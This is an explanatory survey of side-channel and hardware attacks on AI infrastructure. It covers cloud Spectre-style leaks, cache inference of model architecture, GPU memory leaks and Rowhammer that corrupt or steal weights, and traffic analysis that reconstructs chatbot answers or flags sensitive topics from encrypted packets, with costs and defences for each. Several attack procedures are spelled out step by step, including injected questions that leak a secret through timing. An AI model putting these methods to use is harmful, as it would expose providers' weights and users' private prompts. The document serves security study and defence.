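On Amazon's cloud, the attack leaked data belonging to the hypervisor but not tenants' data, which Amazon keeps out of the hypervisor's normal view of memory. Both companies removed the faulty code. Google also added a defence similar to Amazon's and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. The researchers had attacked only their own virtual machines, with permission, on computers rented for their sole use. Google and Amazon confirmed that computers with several tenants run the same hardware and software. VUSec, the researchers' group, concluded that Google's customers had been at direct risk.

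A second attack from 2025, VMScape, targets the processor's branch predictor, which records the branches that programs have taken before. On AMD's Zen processors, the predictor does not distinguish between a tenant's virtual machine and the provider's software. A tenant can therefore train it to misdirect QEMU, a program many providers use to run virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 processor and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. They did not demonstrate reading another tenant's virtual machine.

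The fix is to clear the predictor before QEMU runs again. Clouds that use the Xen hypervisor didn't need it. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, relays the explanation that Xen's virtual machines don't directly trigger a program like QEMU, so the two are much less likely to run in turn on the same core.

Cloudflare Workers separates tenants less strictly. Customers upload small JavaScript programs, and tens of thousands of customers can share a single operating-system process. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) describes how one such program could read another's memory. The attacker's program only had to request the victim's web address, and Cloudflare usually started the victim's program in the same process.

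Cloudflare freezes the clock while a program computes, so the attacker had to time events with a remote server. That timing is far too coarse to detect a single fast read, so the researchers arranged their memory accesses so that one cached block made thousands of later reads faster or slower, and repeated the measurement until the difference was clear. They read a login token they had planted in their own victim program at up to 12 bits per second, with over 99% accuracy. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. In 2021, Cloudflare's own attack had reached 120 bits per hour with the timing server on the same machine.

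Cloudflare had a detector that moved suspicious programs into a separate process, but it acted only when a program finished, and the researchers kept theirs running for hours. The program's constant messages to the timing server also made it look like an ordinary program with heavy network traffic. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and changed how its JavaScript engine stores memory addresses. In September 2025 it also began using a processor feature that denies each program access to the others' memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say this blocks their attack but not every form of Spectre. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

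### What an attacker can learn about a model

A model maker may want to keep secret how many layers a model has, how large they are and how they connect. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) shows how to infer much of this from the cache. A processor running a neural network spends much of its time multiplying matrices whose sizes depend on the sizes of the layers. The libraries that do the multiplication cut each matrix into blocks that fit in the cache, and the block sizes are public or easy to find. An attacker who counts the blocks can therefore estimate the size of the matrix.

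To count them, the attacker watches the cache sets that hold the library's instructions for copying blocks. Each pass of the library's loop leaves a recognisable pattern. In one recorded pass, the program called the first copying routine once, the second 11 times, and then the first two more times.

Suppose the library works through a dimension *k*, the number of inputs to a layer, in blocks of 200, and the attacker counts five passes. Four full blocks would cover only 800 inputs and five cover at most 1,000, so *k* lies between 801 and 1,000. The attacker can narrow it further by timing the passes. The OpenBLAS library, which Yan and colleagues attacked, splits whatever remains at the end equally between the last two passes. If those take three quarters as long as a normal pass, each handles about 150 inputs:

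*k* = 3 × 200 + 2 × 150 = 900

Designers tend to choose regular sizes, so the attacker can also correct small timing errors. If the layer's size has to be a multiple of 64, for instance, an estimate of 900 becomes 896. When a matrix dimension is smaller than two blocks, the attacker has no normal pass to compare with and gets only a range of possible sizes. But the sizes of neighbouring layers have to fit together, which often leaves just one possible value.

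For VGG-16, an image-recognition model, the attack reduced the number of possible designs from more than 5.4 trillion to 16. For ResNet-50, which has a more complicated structure, it reduced the number from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop workstation rather than in a cloud, and they used a general-purpose processor, whereas large models now mostly run on GPUs.

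They did not recover the weights, because the library makes the same calls in the same order whatever numbers the matrices contain. The call pattern reveals only the sizes of the matrices. An attacker would still need suitable data and would have to train each candidate design, which could take hours or days. Knowing the design does make it easier to imitate a model by sending it many queries.

The cache can also leak information about a user's input. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* describes an attack that inferred which category an image-recognition model had assigned to its input. On the most vulnerable model tested, the attack was 99% accurate at identifying specific sensitive categories and 75.6% accurate at distinguishing all categories.

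Speculative execution attacks could in principle read weights from ordinary memory, but they are much too slow to copy a large model. At VMScape's 32 bytes per second, copying the 560 gigabytes of Kimi K2.5 would take about 550 years. Reading a 40-character password would take little more than a second once the attacker knows where it is. If that password gives access to the storage where the weights are kept, the attacker can download them.

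### Whether the effort protects tenants

Others besides Amazon have doubted that such attacks matter. Hertogh and colleagues note that Linux developers had questioned whether anyone could exploit the brief moments when the hypervisor shares a core with a tenant. These doubts have some merit, because the researchers in these demonstrations attacked victims they had set up themselves, and each attack took experts months or years to develop. A criminal who would settle for any company's credentials would do better to search public machine images for forgotten keys.

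Most of that work has to be done only once, though, because the Cloud Run and L1TF Reloaded teams both published their code, and a later attacker can adapt it. It isn't very reassuring that nobody has caught a criminal doing this, because Hertogh and colleagues worked on Amazon's and Google's clouds for several months, and both companies told them that their monitoring had never noticed the attack. Fifteen hours is not long to wait for one valuable key, such as one that protects a model's weights.

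### Defences and their price

Renting a whole computer, the defence Ristenpart's team preferred, keeps other tenants off all its caches. The victims in the L1TF Reloaded experiments used two virtual processors each, while the computer the researchers rented from Amazon had 96. A customer who rented that whole computer to run one such virtual machine would pay for 48 times as many processors as it needed.

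Many server processors run two programs on each core at once to get more work done. Switching this off slows the whole machine considerably, so large providers usually leave it on but reserve each core for one tenant at a time, which slows the machine less. This protects the core's own caches from other tenants, but tenants on different cores still share the last-level cache, which the Cloud Run attack exploited.

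Some Intel processors can divide the last-level cache, giving each program its own part. Prime+Probe then fails, because the attacker can no longer push the victim's data out of the cache. Each program has less cache, so matrix libraries have to split matrices into smaller blocks. Yan and colleagues expected some loss of speed but thought the protection was probably worth it.

Patches vary greatly in how much they slow a system. Clearing the branch predictor had "minimal performance impact in common scenarios", according to the VMScape abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). According to the notes to the Linux kernel's *x86/vmscape* patch, the slowdown is greatest for work that switches often between the hypervisor and programs such as QEMU. Patching code that is open to Spectre slows the system little, but the work is never finished. Google tried in 2020 to remove every half-Spectre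 pattern from its hypervisor, yet Hertogh and colleagues found the one they used after a few hours of reading the code.

Amazon's approach of keeping tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's address space slows machines only slightly and protects against undiscovered attacks. The hypervisor's own data is still exposed, however, and could help an intruder carry out another attack. Newer Intel processors are immune to L1TF, but providers keep old ones in service for years. Google's N1 machines, on which the researchers stole the keys, all use vulnerable processor generations, so a tenant can avoid L1TF by choosing a newer machine type.

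## Leaks and tampering through shared GPUs

Cloud providers can rent out GPUs in several ways, and only some of these put different customers on the same chip. An attack that depends on sharing a chip may therefore work in a laboratory but have no possible victims in a particular cloud.

### How tenants share a GPU

In the simplest arrangement, a customer rents a whole GPU, and no other tenant uses it at the same time. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) thought that Amazon and Microsoft probably did not let customers share a GPU directly, but they could not confirm this because providers publish little about their systems.

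With time-slicing, several programs take turns on the whole chip, and each program's data can stay in GPU memory while the others run. The programs have to run under one operating system, and a failure in one can crash another (Colfax Research, *Sharing NVIDIA GPUs at the System Level*). They often run in containers that share a GPU driver, and a flaw in that shared software can let a program break out of its container. A company may slice the GPUs it rents only among its own staff, but a platform that sells slices to the public puts strangers on the same GPU.

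NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs also offer hardware partitions through a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each partition has its own share of the cache and its own memory channels, so MIG separates workloads much more strictly than time-slicing does.

Tenants can also have whole GPUs to themselves in a server that holds several. These GPUs may still be connected by NVLink, a fast link that lets them exchange data directly.

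Customers of a model API share GPUs more closely than any of these tenants, since a single batch can contain prompts from dozens of customers, but they send only text. The attacks described below, which exploit leftover data, contention or bit flips, require the attacker to run its own program on the GPU, and a model API does not allow that. They mainly threaten tenants who rent part of a GPU, and customers of any model provider that rents GPUs this way.

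### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU contains many compute units, each with a small, fast working area called local memory. Programs use it to store numbers they will need repeatedly. Some GPUs did not reliably clear this memory between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf's attack program, which can be less than ten lines long, reserved some local memory and copied out whatever was already in it.

The leak appeared on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and the two Intel devices tested showed no leak. Researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA's GPUs years earlier, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem. Most clouds use NVIDIA GPUs, which greatly limited the damage.

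The demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, on which the attacker could copy about 5.5 megabytes each time. The victim was chatting with an open model of 7 billion weights. Over the model's 33 layers, this added up to 181 megabytes per query. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker collects fragments of the model's weights, works out which published model they come from, and downloads it.
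2. It keeps copying local memory until it catches the input to the model's last layer. This is only 4 kilobytes long and easy to recognise, because it has zeros on either side.
3. It multiplies that input by the last layer's weights, which it now has, and obtains the token that the victim's model has just produced.

The recovered text had some missing, repeated or slightly wrong words but was easy to follow. The method works only if the attacker can obtain the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf also simplified the demonstration by replacing one of the victim program's multiplication routines with a more typical one that kept the whole input in local memory.

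They observed the leak on multi-user Linux servers and between containers, but did not demonstrate it in a commercial cloud. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, though an M2 laptop was still vulnerable when they retested it in January. Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes for at least some devices, and AMD was still investigating. One AMD driver cleared local memory with a separate GPU program, but an attacker's program could run before it.

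### What contention reveals about a neighbour

Clearing memory does not hide how busy a neighbour is. NVIDIA provides performance counters that help developers measure traffic on NVLink. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found that some counters cover only a program's own traffic, while others cover all traffic on the link. By reading the second kind, a program on one GPU could identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running on another, with 97.8% accuracy. If an administrator restricts access to the counters, an attacker can instead repeatedly send a fixed amount of data over the link and time the transfers, which slow down when the neighbour is using it.

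That experiment placed attacker and victim in the same virtual machine. On Google's cloud, Zhang and colleagues found that the counters also leaked between virtual machines with separate GPUs, even though these did not communicate. They could usually tell which animated character the other virtual machine was rendering. The attacker only had to install an older driver in its own virtual machine, which cloud providers allow. Zhang and colleagues did not try to identify language models this way and left newer generations of NVLink for later work. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another timing channel, in which GPUs interfere with each other through the computer's main memory.

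Hardware partitions should prevent most contention within a chip, but they leave some hardware shared. *Veiled Pathways* describes signals that pass between MIG partitions through changes in the memory's clock frequency and the units that process video and images. Gu, Levine and colleagues attack the partitioned cache itself in *Behind Bars*, using instructions that make a program wait for its earlier memory operations to finish.

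NVIDIA's GH200 joins a processor and a GPU so closely that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. When the GPU has read a block of that memory 256 times, a counter alerts the driver, which moves the block into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (October 2026) found in *PAGE404* that all the MIG partitions on a chip share one pool of counters and one driver. A spy in one partition can keep triggering these moves and time them, and they take longer whenever the neighbour calls the driver, for example to start a GPU program.

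Different models produce different patterns of delay. The spy identified language models and other GPU programs with about 90% accuracy or better, and estimated how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. It could also learn something about a neighbour who was using only the CPU.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not need a shared link. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA said, since the spy learns which model is running and how long the prompt is, but none of the prompt's words. The researchers ran the attack on machines from CloudLab, a research testbed, and Lambda, a neocloud. They could install a modified driver on these machines, which gave them more control than a tenant with one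 partition would have. The experiments show that hardware now for rent has this leak, but they do not show that Lambda puts strangers on the same GH200.

### Changing a neighbour's data with Rowhammer

A GPU's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows nearby. The memory restores every cell's charge many times a second, but a program that opens one row thousands of times between these restorations can drain a nearby cell until its bit changes. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

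Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, by repeatedly opening nearby rows. They had to open a row at least 12,300 times before the memory restored the charge in its neighbours. A GPU takes about four times as long as an ordinary processor to fetch something from memory, so they ran many threads in parallel to open rows fast enough. The memory chips also tracked frequently opened rows and refreshed their neighbours early. They could track only 16 rows in each bank, or section, of memory, so the researchers bypassed this defence by opening up to 24. They found eight bits they could flip in the four banks they tested.

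To damage a model, the attacker reserves the memory that contains a weak cell, then releases it just before the victim loads the model. The memory manager in this experiment, which is widely used in machine learning, immediately reassigns released memory, so part of the model is stored in the weak cell.

The effect depends on which bit of a weight flips. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *f*:

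weight = ± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

Most weights are smaller than 1, so their *E* is at most 14 and its highest bit, worth 16, is 0. If that bit flips to 1, *E* increases by 16 and the weight becomes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as large. For example, a weight of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its *E* is 9, or 01001 in binary. After the flip, *E* is 11001, or 25, and the weight is 1.28 × 2¹⁰, about 1,311. Each output of a layer is a sum of many inputs multiplied by weights, so one enormous weight can swamp all the other terms and pass a wrong number to later layers. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half.

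The measurements match this calculation. Lin and colleagues tried flipping four bits in 16-bit models, two of which fell on the highest exponent bit. A single flip there reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to as little as 0.02%, and four other image models did about as badly. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Flipping the other two bits, which fell in the fraction, had almost no effect.

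#### From wrecked models to stolen ones

Three attacks from 2026 target the GPU's page tables. A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a location in physical memory, and the GPU stores it in the same memory as other data. The attacker flips a bit in one of its own page table entries so that the entry points to another of its page tables. The attacker can then rewrite that table to read or change anything in GPU memory.

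In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method to copy cryptographic keys and language model weights. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. They took full control of the host computer even when the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, was switched on. The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached main memory only with it off. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

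Error correction (ECC) stopped all of these attacks, and NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on. It stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine learning by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by flipping far more bits. Earlier attacks opened the target row no more than once or twice in each refresh interval and spent the rest of the time on decoy rows to divert the chip's defence. The team found that the defence acted only about once every 72 intervals, so they could open the target row much more often. They flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with about 16 in GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes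 fall in the same 16 bytes.

Two wrong bits make the GPU stop every program and wait for a reset. On the A6000, the attacker could cause this about once an hour, enough to keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Three wrong bits are more dangerous, because ECC treats them as a single error, "corrects" a fourth bit and lets the program continue. With one such triple error, Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer while both ECC and the IOMMU were on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

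They ran that attack only on their own A6000. They rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn on ECC. On those cards, they gained control of GPU memory in about a minute, including the search for suitable bits. They attacked only their own virtual machines, and an attack on another customer's data would still require both tenants to share a card.

#### Which cards are vulnerable

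All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, but GPUThor flipped no bits on the A10 or the L4, which also use GDDR6, or on an A30 with HBM2 memory. In the spring, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers also failed to compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. The data-centre GPUs that run the largest models mostly use HBM, which nobody in this research has attacked successfully. HBM may still be vulnerable, because bits have flipped in HBM2 chips on a test bench after a row was opened about 20,000 times. MIG gives further protection against tampering by keeping different tenants' data in separate memory banks.

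NVIDIA issued new advice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In its summary, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, says to use ECC and the IOMMU together, to prefer data-centre GPUs where security matters most, and to review who shares each GPU. Tenants on Amazon's and Google's clouds can set ECC themselves, but the provider controls the IOMMU on the host.

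### Stealing a model from the bus

A tenant who rents a whole GPU is still exposed to people with physical access to the machine. A model's weights usually travel from main memory to the GPU over the PCIe bus, the standard connection for expansion cards. *Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild the complete model. The researchers had to decode undocumented data formats, pick out the relevant packets and put them back in order. On three NVIDIA platforms, the stolen models were exactly as accurate as the originals. The cache attack by Yan and colleagues had recovered only the sizes of the layers. Another tenant could not record the traffic remotely, but a technician in the data centre might. Some newer GPUs can encrypt the data they exchange with the processor, which makes such a recording useless.

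## What encrypted traffic to a hosted model reveals

Someone can observe encrypted traffic from anywhere on the network path between the customer and the provider, such as the same wireless network or a router at an internet provider. Recording a GPU's PCIe traffic, by contrast, takes physical access to the machine. Using the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets, researchers have reconstructed parts of answers, recognised topics and identified the AI tools people were using.

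### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

Chatbots and model APIs use TLS, the same encryption as most websites. TLS hides the content of a message but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

where C is a small constant. If a server sent each answer in one piece, an observer would learn little more than its total length. But many services stream each token in its own packet, so the observer learns the length and timing of every token.

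Suppose an assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash." Language models usually treat the space before a word as part of that word's token. DeepSeek's chatbot added 102 bytes of fixed formatting to each packet when Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured it. A service that did the same would send eight packets:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
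|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 107 | 103 |

The observer subtracts 102 from each size to get the token lengths. Some services instead repeated the whole answer so far in every message, so there the observer subtracts each message's size from the next one's. DeepSeek's API added 264 bytes of formatting per token, so even when a packet held several tokens, an observer could work out their number and total length. A packet of 804 bytes had to contain three tokens with 12 characters between them, because 3 × 264 + 12 = 804.

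### Recovering the text of an answer

A great many sentences fit the same token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, take the sentence "She has a ... and a ..." and look for a four-letter and a five-letter noun to fill the gaps. There are nearly 800,000 combinations. But assistants' answers are quite predictable. They often begin with stock phrases, and each sentence tends to continue the subject of the one before. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models to translate token lengths into English:

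1. A program splits the lengths into rough sentences. A token of one character is almost always a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" has two characters with its space.
2. One model guesses the first sentence. It has learned from GPT-4's answers to hundreds of thousands of general questions.
3. Another model guesses each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous guess.
4. Each model makes several guesses, and the program keeps the most probable one.

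The researchers scored how close each guess was in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. They succeeded with 54.5% of first sentences, while 28.9% scored above 0.9 and about 14% were exactly right. Their abstract gives the first two figures as shares of all responses, but for complete responses the results were 38% and 5.5%. The threshold is also generous, since one guess that counted as a success said alcohol harmed sleep patterns when the original sentence was about liver function. An observer would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, but not which problem the answer described.

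Those results came from clean token lengths. On recorded traffic, the success rate for first sentences was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser, 41% for Microsoft's Copilot and 17.7% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack depended heavily on knowing the assistant's style. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, it succeeded only 5% of the time. An attacker can easily learn the style, since anyone can collect an assistant's answers by using it.

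NetEcho also tries to recover the user's prompt, but the attacker must know what kind of service the victim is using, such as one for medical diagnosis or legal clauses. The attacker first sends thousands of questions to the service and records the traffic for each. A program then looks for recorded conversations with traffic similar to the victim's. With these as examples, one language model writes an answer whose tokens have the observed lengths, and another guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the real service, checks whether the new traffic is closer to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

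Zhang and colleagues counted a conversation as recovered if the guessed prompt and answer were on average at least 50% similar to the real ones, and 95% of conversations met this threshold. Much of this result came from the choice of test data. The medical prompts all followed a template, so the examples the program retrieved scored 0.943 for similarity of meaning before the attack made any guesses, and the scores afterwards were between 0.937 and 0.962. The legal prompts varied more, and the attack raised their score from 0.470 to between 0.540 and 0.580.

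The attack did much better on legal answers. The character-by-character similarity of its reconstructions to the originals rose from 0.416 to 0.896 on DeepSeek's chatbot, though only to 0.493 on the GPT-4o API. Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on API fees and 150 hours of GPU time to attack 1,200 conversations. An observer who knows a service well could probably reconstruct much of a formulaic answer cheaply, but recovering an unusual prompt word for word is still well beyond this method.

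### What uneven speed reveals about a prompt

Making all packets the same size would hide the token lengths but not the speed at which tokens arrive. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, exploited techniques that let a model produce easy text faster than difficult text. One of these is speculative decoding, which takes its idea from the speculative execution that Spectre attacks:

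1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.
3. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and replaces that token. The small model then drafts the next few tokens from there.

Suppose the small model takes 5 milliseconds to draft each token and the large model takes 50 milliseconds to check a five-token draft. Each round then takes 75 milliseconds. The user receives five tokens in that time if the large model accepts the whole draft, but only one if it rejects the first token. Text that the small model can predict, such as a list of consecutive numbers, therefore arrives much faster than other text.

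Carlini and Nasr found signs that OpenAI had adopted techniques that speed up responses to easy requests. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, whereas the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. They could not tell which technique OpenAI used, but an observer doesn't need to know this to carry out the attack. The observer sends sample prompts to the service, records the delays between packets, and trains a classifier on them.

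Carlini and Nasr's classifier could tell medical conversations from programming ones in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases after several exchanges with open models that they ran themselves. On the ChatGPT website, it needed only one answer to do this with about 80% accuracy. It also identified an answer's language from ten options about half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The website tests used packet sizes as well as timing, so their results do not show what timing alone would reveal.

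Such a classifier can also go out of date. One trained on GPT-3.5's traffic worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer would have to keep collecting new samples.

A stronger attack is possible if the attacker can add text to the victim's prompt but cannot see the answer. This could happen if a company's app sends a model its own instructions together with a user's private data. In the experiment, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. The question was worded so awkwardly that the small model always drafted "no". When the correct answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft, so the next token took longer than when "no" was correct.

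A plainly worded question revealed the answer only 56.2% of the time, because both models usually answered correctly. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question repeatedly until the success rate reached 97.2%. They could then ask about the other digits in the same way. They demonstrated this only on open models, with repeated requests containing the same secret.

### Recognising a sensitive topic

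A censor or an employer may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this on 28 hosted models, using one target topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added random spaces to every prompt so that text cached from an earlier request would not change the response time. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

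Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the two, with 100% for a perfect classifier. They write that the score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows only 12 above 98%, one at exactly 98.0% and four between 97.1% and 97.8%. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes were usually enough, and timing alone gave much worse results.

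These scores are high, but nearly half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, whereas almost none would be in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the precision with 10,000 background conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models they report 100% precision at recalls of 5% to 20%, which would let an observer find that share of the target conversations with no false alarms.

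#### How many false alarms to expect

Let *r* be the recall, *f* the share of background conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, and *N* the number of background conversations per target. For each target conversation, the classifier makes on average *r* correct detections and *N* × *f* false alarms, so

precision = *r* / (*r* + *N* × *f*)

With a recall of 10% and 10,000 background conversations per target, tiny changes in *f* make an enormous difference:

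| Background conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per target conversation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 780 | 12.8 | 0.8% |

The 100% figures mean that the classifier made no false alarms in the test, so their significance depends on how many background conversations the test included. McDonald and Bar Or do not give that number, but it can be estimated from their other results. For several models, the estimated precision dropped from 100% to 10.5% when recall rose to 50%. According to the formula, this corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 conversations. A fifth of the 11,716 background questions is 2,343, so the test set probably contained that many and the classifier probably made one false alarm at that recall.

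This test is too small to show that false alarms are as rare as the claim requires. If *f* is the false-alarm rate per conversation, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 2,343 conversations is (1 − *f*)^2343, which is still 5% when *f* is about 3/2343, or one in 780. A test with no false alarms is therefore compatible with a precision of only 0.8%, or about 128 false alarms for every correct detection. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 50%, the test would need about 300,000 background conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or also call for a conservative reading of these estimates.

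The attack could still be useful for surveillance. Even at one false alarm in 780, a flagged conversation would be nearly 80 times as likely to be about the topic as a randomly chosen one. An observer could use the alarms to decide whom to watch more closely, or wait until the same person triggered several. More data would also help. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations for one model, and their classifiers were still improving as they added more.

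### Identifying models, agents and their users

Packet patterns also differ between models. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models. Their abstract reports 97.7% accuracy in identifying the model and 76.7% in identifying which of six kinds of prompt, such as programming or summarising, the user had sent. They also recorded teams of AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, and identified with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. The paper's detailed results are lower, at 95.7% for models, 67.4% for prompts when using only the response traffic, and 86.0% for tasks.

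All the models were fairly small open ones running on the researchers' own server. The classifier only had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a real observer would encounter models and tasks not on the list. Some of the accuracy may come from the server software. The size of the smallest burst of data in a response hardly varied for any one model but differed between most models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this may reflect details such as metadata. Traffic from a commercial provider that formats all its models' output identically might not show this difference.

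The method remained fairly accurate in harder tests. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was still 92.2%. Wrapping prompts in extra instructions reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%, still far above chance. For agent teams, a classifier could identify the task from just one agent's traffic 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. But a classifier trained on one form of organisation was only 52% accurate on the other.

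Agents that use tools are easier to recognise than ordinary chatbots. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the results and another for the summary, while an image generator sends some text, pauses, then sends a large file. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built AgentPrint, a system that identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents somebody was using. It also did fairly well when the traffic included agents it had not been trained on.

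An eavesdropper can roughly profile a person from the agents they use over time, without knowing what they typed. A programmer is more likely to use a debugging agent, and a doctor a diagnostic one. AgentPrint sorted simulated users into 12 occupational groups, and the correct group was among its top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% if the groups were equally common. AgentPrint's top-three accuracy dropped to 58.9% when the researchers included occupations with less use for language models. With the preferences of 49 real people, it was 69.1%.

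### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Providers can add random text to each packet so that its size no longer reveals the token's length. They can also send tokens in batches, or insert dummy packets among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini, a model that was both easy to attack and hard to protect. They tested padding on real traffic and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic:

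| Defence | Topic-detection score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. This is plausible, because a small rise in false alarms sharply lowers precision when the topic is rare. However, they did not publish the false-alarm rates after padding, so the table alone is not enough to confirm it. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried, but not reliably. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them.

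Carlini and Nasr proposed a stricter defence, in which the server sends one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message if no token is ready. If the messages are also the same size, neither their size nor their timing reveals anything about individual tokens. At one message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice essentially no delay, but the service would send 50% to 300% more data. At one every 80 milliseconds, the extra data falls below 10%, and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. That trade-off seems acceptable for a chatbot, since few people would notice the delay.

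Several companies have chosen padding. Cloudflare introduced a fix for its AI services after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. After McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

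Padding doesn't hide the timing of packets, and how much that matters depends on the model. In the NetEcho tests, packet sizes and timing together identified which of ten legal topics a DeepSeek chatbot was discussing 92.9% of the time. Timing alone was enough to identify the topic 54.5% of the time, because DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once and they arrive in distinctive groups. For GPT-4o, timing alone was no better than guessing. On DeepSeek's API, accuracy was still about 94% when 20% more packets were added as dummies, but it fell to 12% when there were as many dummy packets as real ones.

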